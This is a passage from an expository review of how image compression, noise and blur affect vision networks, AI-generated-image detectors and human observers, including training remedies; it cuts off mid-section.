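In 2020, Poyser and colleagues tested how compression affects five tasks harder than naming the main object. Segmentation assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class, such as road or car. Object detection finds and labels each object, pose estimation locates people's joints, and depth estimation estimates the distance to each part of a scene. The fifth task was recognising actions in video.

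They tested a trained network for each of the four image tasks at six JPEG qualities from 95 to 5, then retrained it on images compressed to the same quality as the test images. For segmentation, the score below is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. For detection and pose, it is average precision, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Quality 95 | 50 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 5, after retraining |
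|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.454 | 0.438 | 0.338 | 0.304 | 0.265 | 0.374 |
| Object detection | 0.703 | 0.666 | 0.545 | 0.442 | 0.187 | 0.559 |
| Pose estimation | 0.711 | 0.655 | 0.413 | 0.323 | 0.098 | 0.454 |
| Depth estimation (error, lower is better) | 0.0588 | 0.0587 | 0.0599 | 0.0617 | 0.0749 | 0.0599 |

At JPEG quality 15, pose estimation had lost 42% of its score, while the classifiers in Dodge and Karam (2016) had lost very little. We would expect this difference if locating a wrist takes finer detail than recognising a dog.

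At quality 5, the segmentation overlap score in the table fell by 42%, while the share of correctly labelled pixels fell only from 91% to 78%. Poyser and colleagues call segmentation highly resilient because of the smaller drop in correctly labelled pixels. But roads and buildings fill most of a street scene, so a network can label most pixels correctly while missing many of the small objects.

They suggest that segmentation and depth estimation did relatively well because both networks use an encoder-decoder design, which shrinks the image to a compact summary and then expands it again. This explanation may be right, but the tasks also differ, and a street's broad layout survives compression better than the position of a wrist.

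Retraining helped considerably, raising the object detection score at quality 10 from 0.442 to 0.627. However, each retrained network was tested only at the JPEG quality it was trained on, so the results apply to systems whose designers know in advance how the images will be compressed.

The video network had two parts, one for individual frames and one for the motion between them. Poyser and colleagues compressed the videos with H.264, a common format in which a higher setting means more compression. Between settings 23 and 40, the frame part's accuracy fell only from 79% to 75%, while the motion part's fell from 70% to 39%. Retraining at setting 40 lowered the motion part's accuracy further, to 9%.

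Most of the motion part's loss came between settings 23 and 25. That is a surprisingly small change in compression for such an effect, so something else about re-encoding the videos may have contributed. Even so, the same compressed files harmed one part of the system far more than the other.

More recent work on object classifiers finds thresholds similar to the one Dodge and Karam found in 2016. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) reports that JPEG compression at quality 25 left the accuracy of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer intact, while quality 5 greatly reduced the transformer's accuracy.

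JPEG's standard quantization table was designed for human eyes, and other tables can suit networks better. *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) adapts JPEG to neural networks and compares it with the default at the same file size. The adapted version kept more edge detail or better contrast with the background. In two ImageNet examples, the small network MobileNetV2 labelled the adapted version correctly and the default version wrongly. These are only two examples, but the paper also reports consistent gains over three datasets. Some of the harm from heavy compression therefore depends on which details the table discards, not just how many.

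### Why detectors of generated images depend on faint traces

A detector of AI-generated images is a classifier with two classes, real and generated. Many detectors look for faint irregularities that image generators leave in the pixels, for example when they enlarge a small internal image to full size. A detector can't rely on the features that identify a cat, such as ears and whiskers, because generated cats have them too.

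One way to expose these traces is to filter out most of the picture. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Synthetic Image Detection with Enhanced RGB-Noise Representation Learning*, use filters whose central weight is −1 and whose other weights sum to 1. The output is a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels minus the central pixel. It is zero in flat areas and small in smooth ones, so most of the picture cancels out, leaving a residual of fine irregularities that includes traces of enlargement and of any earlier compression.

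JPEG removes much of this residual. At quality 50, the step for the finest pattern is 99, so any coefficient below 49.5 becomes zero. A fine checkerboard therefore disappears unless it is stronger than about 12 grey levels. At quality 90, the limit is about 2.4 grey levels. A strong outline exceeds both limits, but a trace of one or two grey levels does not. Compression can therefore remove the traces a detector relies on without making cats harder to recognise.

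### Learning the file format instead of the fake

The datasets commonly used to train detectors make the problem worse. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined six of them in *Fake or JPEG?*. In all six, the generated images were stored as lossless PNGs, while all or most of the photographs had been compressed as JPEGs. A detector can score well on such data by learning to recognise JPEG compression.

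To test this, Grommelt and colleagues trained ResNet-50 detectors on one of the six, GenImage, which pairs ImageNet photographs with images from eight generators. When they compressed the generated images, the detectors classified more of them as real. This result was inconclusive on its own, because compression could also have removed traces of the generator.

They therefore ran a second test on real photographs of faces stored as PNG files. One detector classified 80% of these as real, rising to 95% after compression at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Real photographs have no generator traces to lose, so the detector must have treated compression as a sign that an image was real.

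Retraining with every image at JPEG quality 96 reduced the problem. The table shows accuracy averaged over all pairs of training and test generators; guessing would give 50%.

| Quality of the test images | Trained on the original files | Trained with everything at quality 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

Removing the false cue helped most under light compression. At quality 60, the retrained detectors still performed close to chance. JPEG may have removed most of the genuine traces at that quality, or training at a single mild quality may have prepared the detectors poorly for heavier compression.

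Matching the file formats does not remove every such cue, because a photograph permanently loses some fine detail when it is compressed. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, passed photographs through the part of an image generator that encodes and decodes pictures. The copies looked identical to the originals but had more high-frequency content. SAFE, a detector that relies on high frequencies, flagged 93% of the copies as generated, but far fewer after Chen and colleagues removed some of the highest frequencies. They think SAFE was responding to the amount of fine detail rather than to anything specific to generated images.

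Test sets can have the same flaw. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test set in which all the real images share one table of JPEG step sizes and all the generated images share another. A program could separate the two groups perfectly by reading the table at the start of each file, without using any pixel data.

Such data can produce misleading scores even for detectors that need no training. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested a method that passes an image through a generator's encoder and decoder and measures how much the image changes, on the theory that generated images change less. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random generated image as more suspicious than a random real one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

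On the original files, one version of the method appeared to improve with compression, from 0.740 to 0.762 at quality 50. The photographs were already JPEG files and the fakes were not, so further compression affected their scores differently. When Zhou and Wang first re-saved everything at quality 95, the improvement halved, from 0.022 to 0.011. Nearly all of the remaining improvement came from one generator, BigGAN. Another version of the method, which measured the changes with a different network, fell from 0.835 to 0.775, as expected.

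### What happens to compressed fakes

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) retrained 11 detectors on the same images and tested them on 25 sets of real and generated images. They then compressed the test images at JPEG quality 50. The table shows the results for six of the detectors.

| Detector | Fakes caught, original | Fakes caught, quality 50 | Real images accepted, original | Real images accepted, quality 50 |
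|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27.9% | 0.1% | 95.7% | 100% |
| SAFE | 63.0% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 100% |
| AIDE | 67.0% | 1.5% | 88.1% | 98.9% |
| FreqNet | 66.4% | 1.4% | 65.9% | 99.5% |
| CNNDetection | 11.6% | 17.2% | 98.2% | 94.3% |
| CLIPDetection | 71.5% | 33.0% | 73.3% | 91.1% |

Eight of the 11 detectors caught at most 1.5% of the compressed fakes. They classified nearly every image as real, which gives an overall accuracy of about 50% when there are equal numbers of real and generated images. Random guessing would have the same accuracy but would catch half of the fakes. To get a fake past these detectors, someone would only have to save it again as an ordinary JPEG.

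If a detector still gives fakes higher scores than photographs, lowering its threshold would catch some of them. Average precision measures this ability to rank fakes above photographs, and chance in the same test is about 50%. SAFE's average precision fell from 82.6% to 48.7%, so no threshold would help it. LaDeDa, which also caught no compressed fakes, fell from 79.3% to 61.6%, so its scores could still separate fakes from photographs a little.

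The ResNet-50 result is the most informative because the same design appears in both kinds of test. It kept its accuracy at quality 25 when classifying objects, but lost almost all its ability to detect fakes at quality 50, where JPEG discards considerably less. The difference must therefore come from the signal each task needs and the training that taught the network to use it.

Noise had a similar effect. Gaussian noise with σ = 4, which is weaker than the mildest noise in the 2016 experiment, reduced the share of fakes that SAFE caught from 63% to 1.2%.

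### Detectors that hold up better

CLIPDetection kept more of its ability to detect fakes than the other detectors did. It adds a simple classifier to features from CLIP, a network trained on a huge collection of pictures and captions. Because CLIP was not trained to spot fakes, its features depend less on the faint traces left by any one generator. CLIPDetection still missed two thirds of the compressed fakes and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the uncompressed real images.

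*RA-Det* (2026) found the same pattern under much lighter compression, at JPEG qualities from 95 to 85. Two detectors that rely on local pixel traces lost more accuracy than one based on CLIP. RA-Det's method, which uses differences in how real and generated images respond to small disturbances, did best.

How stable a CLIP-based detector is under JPEG compression depends a lot on how it uses the CLIP features. Sonoda and Srinivasan (2026), in *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection*, add fine noise to an image and measure how much its CLIP features change. The features of generated images tend to change less. This method lost a moderate amount of accuracy under JPEG, while DTAD, the strongest earlier method on the same uncompressed images, fell almost to chance under heavier compression.

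Better training data seems to help more. Chen and colleagues made their training fakes by passing photographs through the encoder and decoder described above, then gave each fake the high frequencies of the original photograph. A detector can't separate such pairs by their amount of fine detail, so it has to learn other differences. They tested the detector on GenImage after saving its generated images as JPEG files at quality 96, to match the photographs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on real and on generated images, was 95.5%, compared with 50.3% for SAFE. At quality 60, it was still 9.3 percentage points ahead of the next-best detector.

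*Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) also matches the formats of real and generated images, and it changes the training task. Its detector, CuRe, learns to estimate the proportions of a photograph and a generated image in a blend of the two. CuRe's balanced accuracy averaged 89.7% over ten benchmarks, compared with 84.5% for the second-best detector, built by Chen and colleagues. The benchmarks differ in generators and image sources as well as image quality, so the lead does not measure tolerance of JPEG alone.

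*FAIR* (2026) describes a training method that made the detector PatchCraft 18.55 percentage points more accurate at JPEG quality 95 but less accurate at quality 50. The paper attributes the loss to the edges of JPEG's blocks, which add new fine structure as the image's original fine structure disappears. It calls quality 50 extreme compression, although object classifiers can work at much lower quality settings.

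Some detectors that look for fine traces remain accurate under heavy compression. *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) reports accuracy above 92% at JPEG quality 30 for a method based on noise residuals. Since JPEG does not always erase every usable trace, the failures of other detectors must partly reflect what they learned to look for. Accuracy also depends on which generator made the image. In *DailyBench* (2026), the detector FPD, trained on images from Qwen-Image, remained nearly perfect on that generator at quality 50 but scored 82% on FLUX.2 and 74% on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

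These figures come from different test images, so they can't be used as a ranking. Most of the tests also compress each picture only once. *GlobalForge* (2026) notes that robustness tests usually apply one kind of damage at a time, whereas pictures shared online may be resized and compressed several times. RealChain, a test set of images processed this way, is harder. CuRe had the highest balanced accuracy on it among the ten detectors in its comparison, at 79.7%, and the next best scored 67.9%.

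## People and networks compared on the same degraded images

A classifier may fail on a blurred or noisy photograph because the damage destroyed the information needed to recognise the object, or because the network fails to use information that is still there. Showing the same picture to people helps to tell these cases apart, because if they recognise the object, the information must have survived. It may have survived even when people fail, since Yin and colleagues' networks correctly labelled half of a set of high-frequency pictures that people could barely see.

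### Ten breeds of dog

Dodge and Karam compared people and networks on the same degraded images in 2017 and published a journal version in 2019. They used ten dog breeds from ImageNet, such as the border collie and the dalmatian, because related classes are hard to tell apart. Fifteen people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Dodge and Karam removed one participant who got 8% of the clean images right, about the same as guessing. Average accuracy on clean images was 92.9%.

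Participants first looked through 25 labelled photographs of each breed, which they could look at again while answering. They had to choose one of the ten breeds, with no "don't know" option. The test used 100 photographs at five strengths of blur, with σ from 2 to 10 pixels, and another 100 at five strengths of noise, with σ from 40 to 200.

The three networks were VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. Dodge and Karam started with versions already trained on ImageNet and gave each a new last layer for the ten breeds. They trained this layer on the same 250 clean photographs the participants had studied. They also fine-tuned copies of the networks on blurred or noisy images, keeping half of each training batch clean.

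People and networks did about equally well on clean images. People were far more accurate on blurred and noisy ones, and fine-tuning the networks reduced the gap without closing it. Human accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, while the opposite was true of the networks.

Dodge and Karam also compared the mistakes by counting how often people and networks mistook each breed for each of the others, then correlating the human counts with the networks' counts. The correlations were low, which they took as a sign that people and networks represent images differently. This evidence is fairly weak because there are 90 possible confusions among ten breeds, and a network gave at most 100 answers at each level of distortion, so most of the counts must have been zero or one. With so few errors, two systems with the same tendencies could easily produce a low correlation.

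### How the order of the pictures affected the scores

Participants first saw each photograph at its strongest distortion. If they named the breed correctly, Dodge and Karam assumed they would also recognise every milder version and didn't show them that photograph again. After a wrong answer, they saw it later with less distortion, continuing down to the clean version if needed. This saved time and kept people from remembering a clearer version of the picture, but it also gave them credit for lucky guesses.

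Someone who guesses independently among ten breeds has a 10% chance of being right on each try. The chance of being right at least once in n tries is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 47% after six. A network that outputs "dalmatian" every time is right only for the dalmatians, however many tries it gets.

| Version of the picture | Score from independent guesses | Score from repeating one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest distortion | 10% | 10% |
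| Second strongest | 19% | 10% |
| Third | 27% | 10% |
| Fourth | 34% | 10% |
| Weakest distortion | 41% | 10% |
| Clean | 47% | 10% |

A participant who realised that only missed pictures came back could do even better by ruling out earlier answers, reaching 60% after six tries.

Dodge and Karam put the networks through the same sequence so that people would have no advantage. But the sequence only helps a system whose answers vary, and under heavy distortion the networks without fine-tuning mostly answered with one or two breeds. Suppose that a person and a network can each recognise 60% of the pictures at the weakest distortion. The person would score 76% with independent guesses on the rest, while the network would score 64% if it gave the same answer for every picture it couldn't recognise.

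So the procedure probably exaggerated the human lead, especially at the milder levels, but is unlikely to have created that lead. The fine-tuned networks were less prone to repeating an answer and still did much worse than people, and laboratory experiments without repeated pictures also found a large human lead under noise.

### Brief glimpses in the laboratory

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) collected 82,880 answers from people under controlled conditions. Participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a burst of patterned noise, and then chose one of 16 everyday classes such as dog, car or chair. The short exposure was meant to make the comparison with networks fairer. The networks process a picture in a single pass, whereas the brain also sends signals back from later stages to earlier ones,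 and the noise limits this feedback.

The twelve manipulations included greyscale, low contrast, blur, rotation, noise and several more unusual distortions. The networks GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 were tested on the same manipulations. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People had a small lead under low contrast and a larger one under blur, noise and rotation.

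*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) gives exact figures for noise. It is an earlier version of the study and used a partly different set of networks. Five people took part, and nobody saw the same picture twice.

| | No noise | Mild noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

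VGG-16 was nine percentage points ahead of people on images without noise and 31 points behind them on images with it. The noise added a random value between −0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That corresponds to a σ of about 15 on a 0–255 scale. But the experimenters had first reduced the contrast to 30%, so the noise was as strong relative to the picture as noise with σ = 49 would be at full contrast. That is about the middle of the range used in the 2016 experiment.

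The study also measured how much noise reduced people and networks to the same accuracy, about 46%. People fell to that accuracy at a noise limit of ±0.35, VGG-16 at ±0.10, GoogLeNet at ±0.08 and AlexNet at ±0.06. By this measure, people tolerated between three and six times as much noise as the networks.

People also had a large lead on eidolons, computer-made distortions that scramble a picture locally and that hardly anyone sees in daily life. At one intermediate strength, people got 75% right and the networks 38%. People therefore don't need experience with a particular distortion to do better than the networks, so a lifetime of seeing snow, fog and poor light doesn't fully explain their lead. Such experience does help networks a lot. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on a distortion could beat people on it.

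### Drifting towards a favourite answer

As the pictures got worse, people kept using all 16 classes about equally, while each network increasingly assigned pictures to one or two classes. With noise of ±0.35, AlexNet classified 92% of the pictures as "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 classified 63% as "dog".

The experimenters measured this drift by the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

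where pᵢ is the share of answers that go to class i. Using all 16 classes equally gives 4 bits, and giving the same answer every time gives 0. AlexNet and GoogLeNet fell almost to 0 under heavy noise.

In the blur test by Vasiljevic and colleagues, the entropy measured how widely VGG-16 spread its confidence across classes for a single picture, and it rose as the picture got blurrier. The two results are compatible, because a network can have low confidence in every prediction and still give "bottle" a slightly higher score than any other class each time.

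The classes the networks favoured changed with the distortion and did not simply reflect how common each class was in the training data. ResNet-152 chose "bottle" under strong uniform noise but "dog" or "bird" when the experimenters scrambled the positions of the stripe patterns that make up an image. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a network may treat noise as part of the object's surface, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the object. They didn't test this idea, but it would explain why the favoured class depends on the kind of noise.

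One way to make the network's answers more varied is to even out its confidence scores, then pick each answer at random in proportion to them. But Geirhos and colleagues found that this greatly reduces accuracy.

### Do people and networks fail on the same pictures?

Two systems can have the same accuracy but misclassify entirely different images. Error consistency measures how much their errors overlap. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced it in *Beyond accuracy*, adapting the statistic Cohen's kappa (κ).

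Let c_obs be the share of pictures on which both systems are right or both are wrong. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If the systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose a person labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly and a network labels 70 correctly. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If both are right on 60 pictures and both are wrong on 10, they agree on 70, and κ is (0.70 − 0.62)/0.38, or 0.21. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. This pair could not reach 1 because their accuracies differ. Even if the person correctly labeled every picture the network did, they would agree on only 90 pictures, and κ would be 0.74.

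Geirhos and colleagues calculated κ for pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. It averaged 0.33 between two people, but was only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50 and 0.08 between people and AlexNet. κ was much higher between networks, at 0.71 for ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system of primates. Because such networks tend to fail on the same images, combining several of them would correct fewer errors than one might hope.

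These hybrid pictures are an extreme case. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) review a broader comparison of 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy overall, and two exceeded it. But even for the best networks, κ with people was only about half the κ between people.

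Small differences in κ mean little. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that with 400 pictures the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks. When they recalculated the results for the 52 networks with confidence intervals, the gap between people and networks remained, but every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. They recommend using at least 1,000 pictures per comparison. They also recommend an accuracy of around 75%, because κ becomes unreliable when either side makes very few errors.

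### Texture, shape and fine detail

A popular explanation for these differences is that people recognise objects by shape and networks by texture. As noise increases, it hides a cat's fur before its outline, so a system that relies on fur would fail first. The main evidence is an experiment by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues that used pictures combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. People nearly always classified these pictures by shape, while standard networks usually classified them by texture.

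Other experiments support the same conclusion. Wichmann and Geirhos describe one in which AlexNet and VGG-19 did poorly on silhouettes, outline drawings and glass figurines, which have a clear shape but lack the usual surface. They also describe BagNet, a network that processes small patches of a picture separately and can't use their arrangement. It learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and its errors and the features it responded to were similar to those of VGG-16 and ResNet-152. Ordinary networks may therefore make little use of an object's overall layout.

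Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the tests with hybrid pictures. The "texture" taken from the second object often includes pieces of its outline and its colours. It also covers the background, so it fills more of the picture than the shape does. Participants answered by clicking icons that showed each class in silhouette, which may have prompted them to look for shapes.

In their own experiment, Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from the images at a time and had 20 people classify them by choosing from written class names. A standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its original accuracy when they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares, which destroys the overall layout. It kept about the same, 80%, when they smoothed the surfaces, but only 28% after a finer 6 by 6 shuffle. Better training with the same basic design raised the 6 by 6 figure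 to 62%, closer to the 76% that people kept.

This experiment is also biased, because most of its pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. Those pictures may contain more clues than usual for such a network, so it could lose one and still classify them correctly. BagNet doesn't settle the question either, because a small patch can show the outline of an ear as well as the texture of fur.

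The evidence supports a weaker explanation better than the original one. Standard networks depend heavily on small local details, both texture and the outlines of parts, while people can rely on the larger arrangement of parts when those details disappear. This would explain why networks struggle with both noise and blur, even if they don't ignore shape.

### Does training on blur make networks more like people?

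If the problem is that networks rely too much on fine detail, the cause could be training on sharp photographs. Jang and Tong (2024) point out in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* that human vision is blurry much of the time. We see fine detail only at the centre of our gaze, and the lens takes a moment to refocus when we look from a near object to a far one.

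Eight convolutional designs were each trained in three ways: on sharp pictures only, with occasional blur, and with strong blur. For strong blur, σ was 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels with equal probability. The blur-trained networks had their strongest responses at lower frequencies than the standard networks. Those trained with strong blur also classified hybrid pictures by shape much more often than the standard networks, though still less often than people.

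Jang and Tong then compared the networks with brain scans of ten people who had looked at clear and filtered pictures of objects. For each brain area, they worked out which pictures produced similar patterns of activity, and checked whether the same pictures produced similar responses in a network. The blur-trained networks matched the brain better, both in early visual areas and in areas that respond to whole objects. The networks trained on strong blur also better matched scans of eight other people looking at objects hidden in noise, even though these networks had not been trained on noise.

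Blur-trained networks resembled the human brain partly because they shared one of its weaknesses. When a filter left only fine detail in the pictures, standard networks told the objects apart very well, but early visual areas in the brain gave similar responses to different objects, and blur-trained networks also confused them.

The advantage was less clear in recordings from single neurons in monkeys. Blur training improved predictions for the first two visual areas, V1 and V2, but made no difference for two later ones, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects. This suggests blur training mostly improves the early stages of processing.

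Another study, *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, found that training on a mix of sharp and blurred images made networks more tolerant of blur but hardly improved their recognition of overall shape. This seems to conflict with the strong shift towards shape that Jang and Tong saw. The hybrid test may explain the difference, because it counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture. A network that loses its response to texture can therefore score a higher share of shape answers without getting better at recognising shapes.

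### Blurring the test pictures instead

In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the pictures just before feeding them to the network, without changing its training. They tested a large vision transformer from OpenCLIP, an open-source family of CLIP networks, on the same 17 sets of pictures as the comparison of 52 networks.

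| | κ with people | Share of shape answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred with σ = 2.5 | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

A little blur reduced the gap in κ by more than half. For comparison, Wolff and colleagues report that κ stayed well below 0.2 for the networks Jang and Tong had trained on blurred images.

They think the blur works because it imitates what people see in a 200-millisecond glimpse, when the eye and the early visual system pass on little fine detail. To check this, they replaced the blur with a filter based on measured human sensitivity to different frequencies at that exposure, and κ was almost the same, at 0.365. If they are right, earlier experiments exaggerated how differently people and networks process pictures, because the networks were using detail that the participants had no time to see.

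The blur also brought the network's accuracy down to the human level. This alone can raise κ, but it is probably not the main reason for the improvement, because the formula above allows a κ of up to 0.84 even with accuracies of 78% and 72%. The accuracy differences may be larger for individual distortions, however, and the published averages don't show how much they matter.

On accuracy alone, people have mostly lost their lead over networks. The unblurred OpenCLIP network was already six percentage points ahead of people on average, and *LAION-C* (2025) reports that the best models match or slightly surpass people on a newer set of distortions. Blur has been the most persistent exception. Wichmann and Geirhos report that none of the 52 networks came close to people on blurred pictures, not even the networks that beat people overall.

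Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) looked at such exceptions more closely in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* They reanalysed answers from the same collection of pictures, but grouped the distortions by how difficult people found them, since a given setting for blur and a given setting for noise have no common scale. Their score is

Δ = (mean for distorted pictures − mean for undistorted pictures) / s,

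where each participant's accuracy p is first converted to ln(p/(1 − p)), and s is the standard deviation for undistorted pictures. A large negative Δ means that people found the distortion very hard.

People did better than chance in 54 of the 65 conditions. A network's failure in the other 11 is weak evidence of a flaw in the network, because those images may no longer contain enough information to classify. People often beat the networks on blurred images in conditions that were hard but still possible for people.

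Xu and colleagues also found that people's errors agreed with each other more than any network's errors agreed with people's. Models trained on both images and text came closest most consistently. Under milder distortions, convolutional networks are more human-like than vision transformers according to the paper's abstract, but less human-like according to its introduction.

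## Training on degraded images

In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2017) fine-tuned VGG-16 on noisy or blurred photographs, a remedy they had put off in their 2016 study. Each version became much better at classifying images with the corruption it was trained on but improved little, if at all, on the other. In most applications nobody knows in advance which corruption to expect, so later researchers have mostly looked for training methods that also help with corruptions absent from the training images.

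### Fine-tuning on noise or blur

Dodge and Karam used four small image collections. One of them, Caltech101, has about a hundred classes of everyday objects, and they trained on 25 photographs per class. They first fine-tuned VGG-16 on clean photographs, then fine-tuned one copy with noise and another with blur. They degraded half of each batch of 32 images, drawing σ at random from 0 to 100 for noise or from 0 to 10 pixels for blur. The other half stayed clean so that the network would still work on good photographs. Vasiljevic and colleagues had already found that this even split worked best for blur.

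They tested each network at ten strengths of each corruption and computed the area under the accuracy curve. This score is roughly the average accuracy over the whole range, and a score of 1 means every answer was right at every strength. The table gives the results for Caltech101.

| Network | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Trained on noise | 0.79 | 0.40 |
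| Trained on blur | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Trained on both | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Training on blurred images doubled the score on blurred images but did not improve the score on noisy ones. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the score on noisy images fell slightly, from 0.52 to 0.49. Dodge and Karam chose blur and noise because noise adds fine detail to an image while blur removes it.

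One network can learn to handle both blur and noise with a small loss of accuracy. The network trained on both did as well as the noise specialist on noise and slightly worse than the blur specialist on blur. The loss was larger in *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Zhou and colleagues. According to Dodge and Karam's summary, the combined network in that paper made many more errors than the specialists did on their own corruptions.

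### A mixture of experts

To avoid this compromise, Dodge and Karam kept all three networks (clean, noise and blur) as "experts" and combined their answers. If p is an expert's list of confidence scores for an image x, the mixture's scores are

p_mix(x) = w₁ p_clean(x) + w₂ p_noise(x) + w₃ p_blur(x),

where the weights w sum to one and depend on the image. Suppose the three experts look at a noisy photograph of a cat and give "cat" confidences of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. With equal weights, the mixture's confidence in "cat" is 0.4. With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it rises to 0.61.

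A small extra network, the gating network, supplies the weights. To train it, Dodge and Karam first found the best weights for each corruption at each strength. They used labelled images with that damage and searched for the weights that minimised the sum of −log p_mix over the correct labels, which is small when the mixture gives those labels high probability. They used one set of weights for all images with the same damage because the best weights for individual images proved hard to predict. The best weights were fairly even for mild damage, but for heavy damage the matching specialist got much more weight than the others.

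They then trained the gating network to predict these weights from the image alone, by minimising the squared difference between its output and the best weights. The gating network has seven convolutional layers and 98,500 parameters, compared with about 135 million for each expert. Users don't have to specify whether a photograph is noisy or blurred, or how badly.

The mixture matched or slightly beat both specialists on Caltech101. It has three times as many parameters as the single network trained on both corruptions, but on Caltech101 it beat that network only under blur, by 0.72 to 0.68. The advantage was larger on Caltech256, which has more classes, where the mixture scored 0.57 on noise and 0.41 on blur and the single network scored 0.52 and 0.35. Using only the expert with the highest weight gave 0.79 on noise and 0.71 on blur on Caltech101, so most of the benefit comes from picking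 the right specialist, not from blending.

All these tests used the same two corruptions as the training, so they don't show how the mixture would handle a photograph taken in fog, for which it has no matching expert.

Dodge and Karam also tried to save parameters by letting the experts share layers. When the experts had separate convolutional layers but shared the later, fully connected ones, the mixture shrank from 405 million parameters to 164 million, and its average score on Caltech101 rose slightly, from 0.76 to 0.77. When the experts shared the convolutional layers and adapted only the later ones, the score fell to 0.64. Adapting only the first four convolutional layers gave a score of 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the clean network. A network evidently has to deal with noise and blur early, before the damage spreads to later layers.

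### Testing on unfamiliar noise

Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted images for their 2018 comparison of networks with people. They used the same 16 classes and trained each network on one distortion. Each network did very well on the distortion it was trained on, so the design could clearly handle it.

Geirhos and colleagues took a network trained only on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and tested it on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. Its accuracy fell to about chance, which is 6% with 16 classes, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to a person. A network trained only on uniform noise did just as badly on salt-and-pepper noise.

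Training on a wider variety of images didn't make networks robust to unfamiliar noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight kinds of images each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight kinds, but they classified only 11 to 14% of images correctly when tested on the noise left out of their training. A network trained specifically on that noise got over 70% right.

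Learning does not always transfer this badly between kinds of noise. When Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise of varying strength, its accuracy on impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, rose from 42% to 68%. Several differences between the experiments could explain the better transfer. In particular, Geirhos and colleagues removed the colour and reduced the contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, so their network trained on salt-and-pepper noise faced three unfamiliar changes at once. Their result is probably not typical.

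### Why training on noise can hurt under fog

Training on one corruption can also make a network worse at handling another. Yin and colleagues explain this in terms of frequency. To measure each network's sensitivity to different frequencies, they added a stripe pattern with a single frequency and orientation to a thousand test images at a fixed strength, then recorded the network's error rate. They repeated the test for every other pattern and plotted the error rates as a Fourier heat map, a grid with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

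A network trained on clean images made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest. Adversarial training, which trains on images with worst-case perturbations, had the same effect.

Yin and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad variations of light and colour. Such a network should lose less accuracy when noise or blur destroys the fine detail, but more under fog and reduced contrast, which mainly change the broad variations.

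The accuracies below are averages over the five severity levels of CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the small CIFAR-10 pictures. Shot noise is the graininess of pictures taken in low light.

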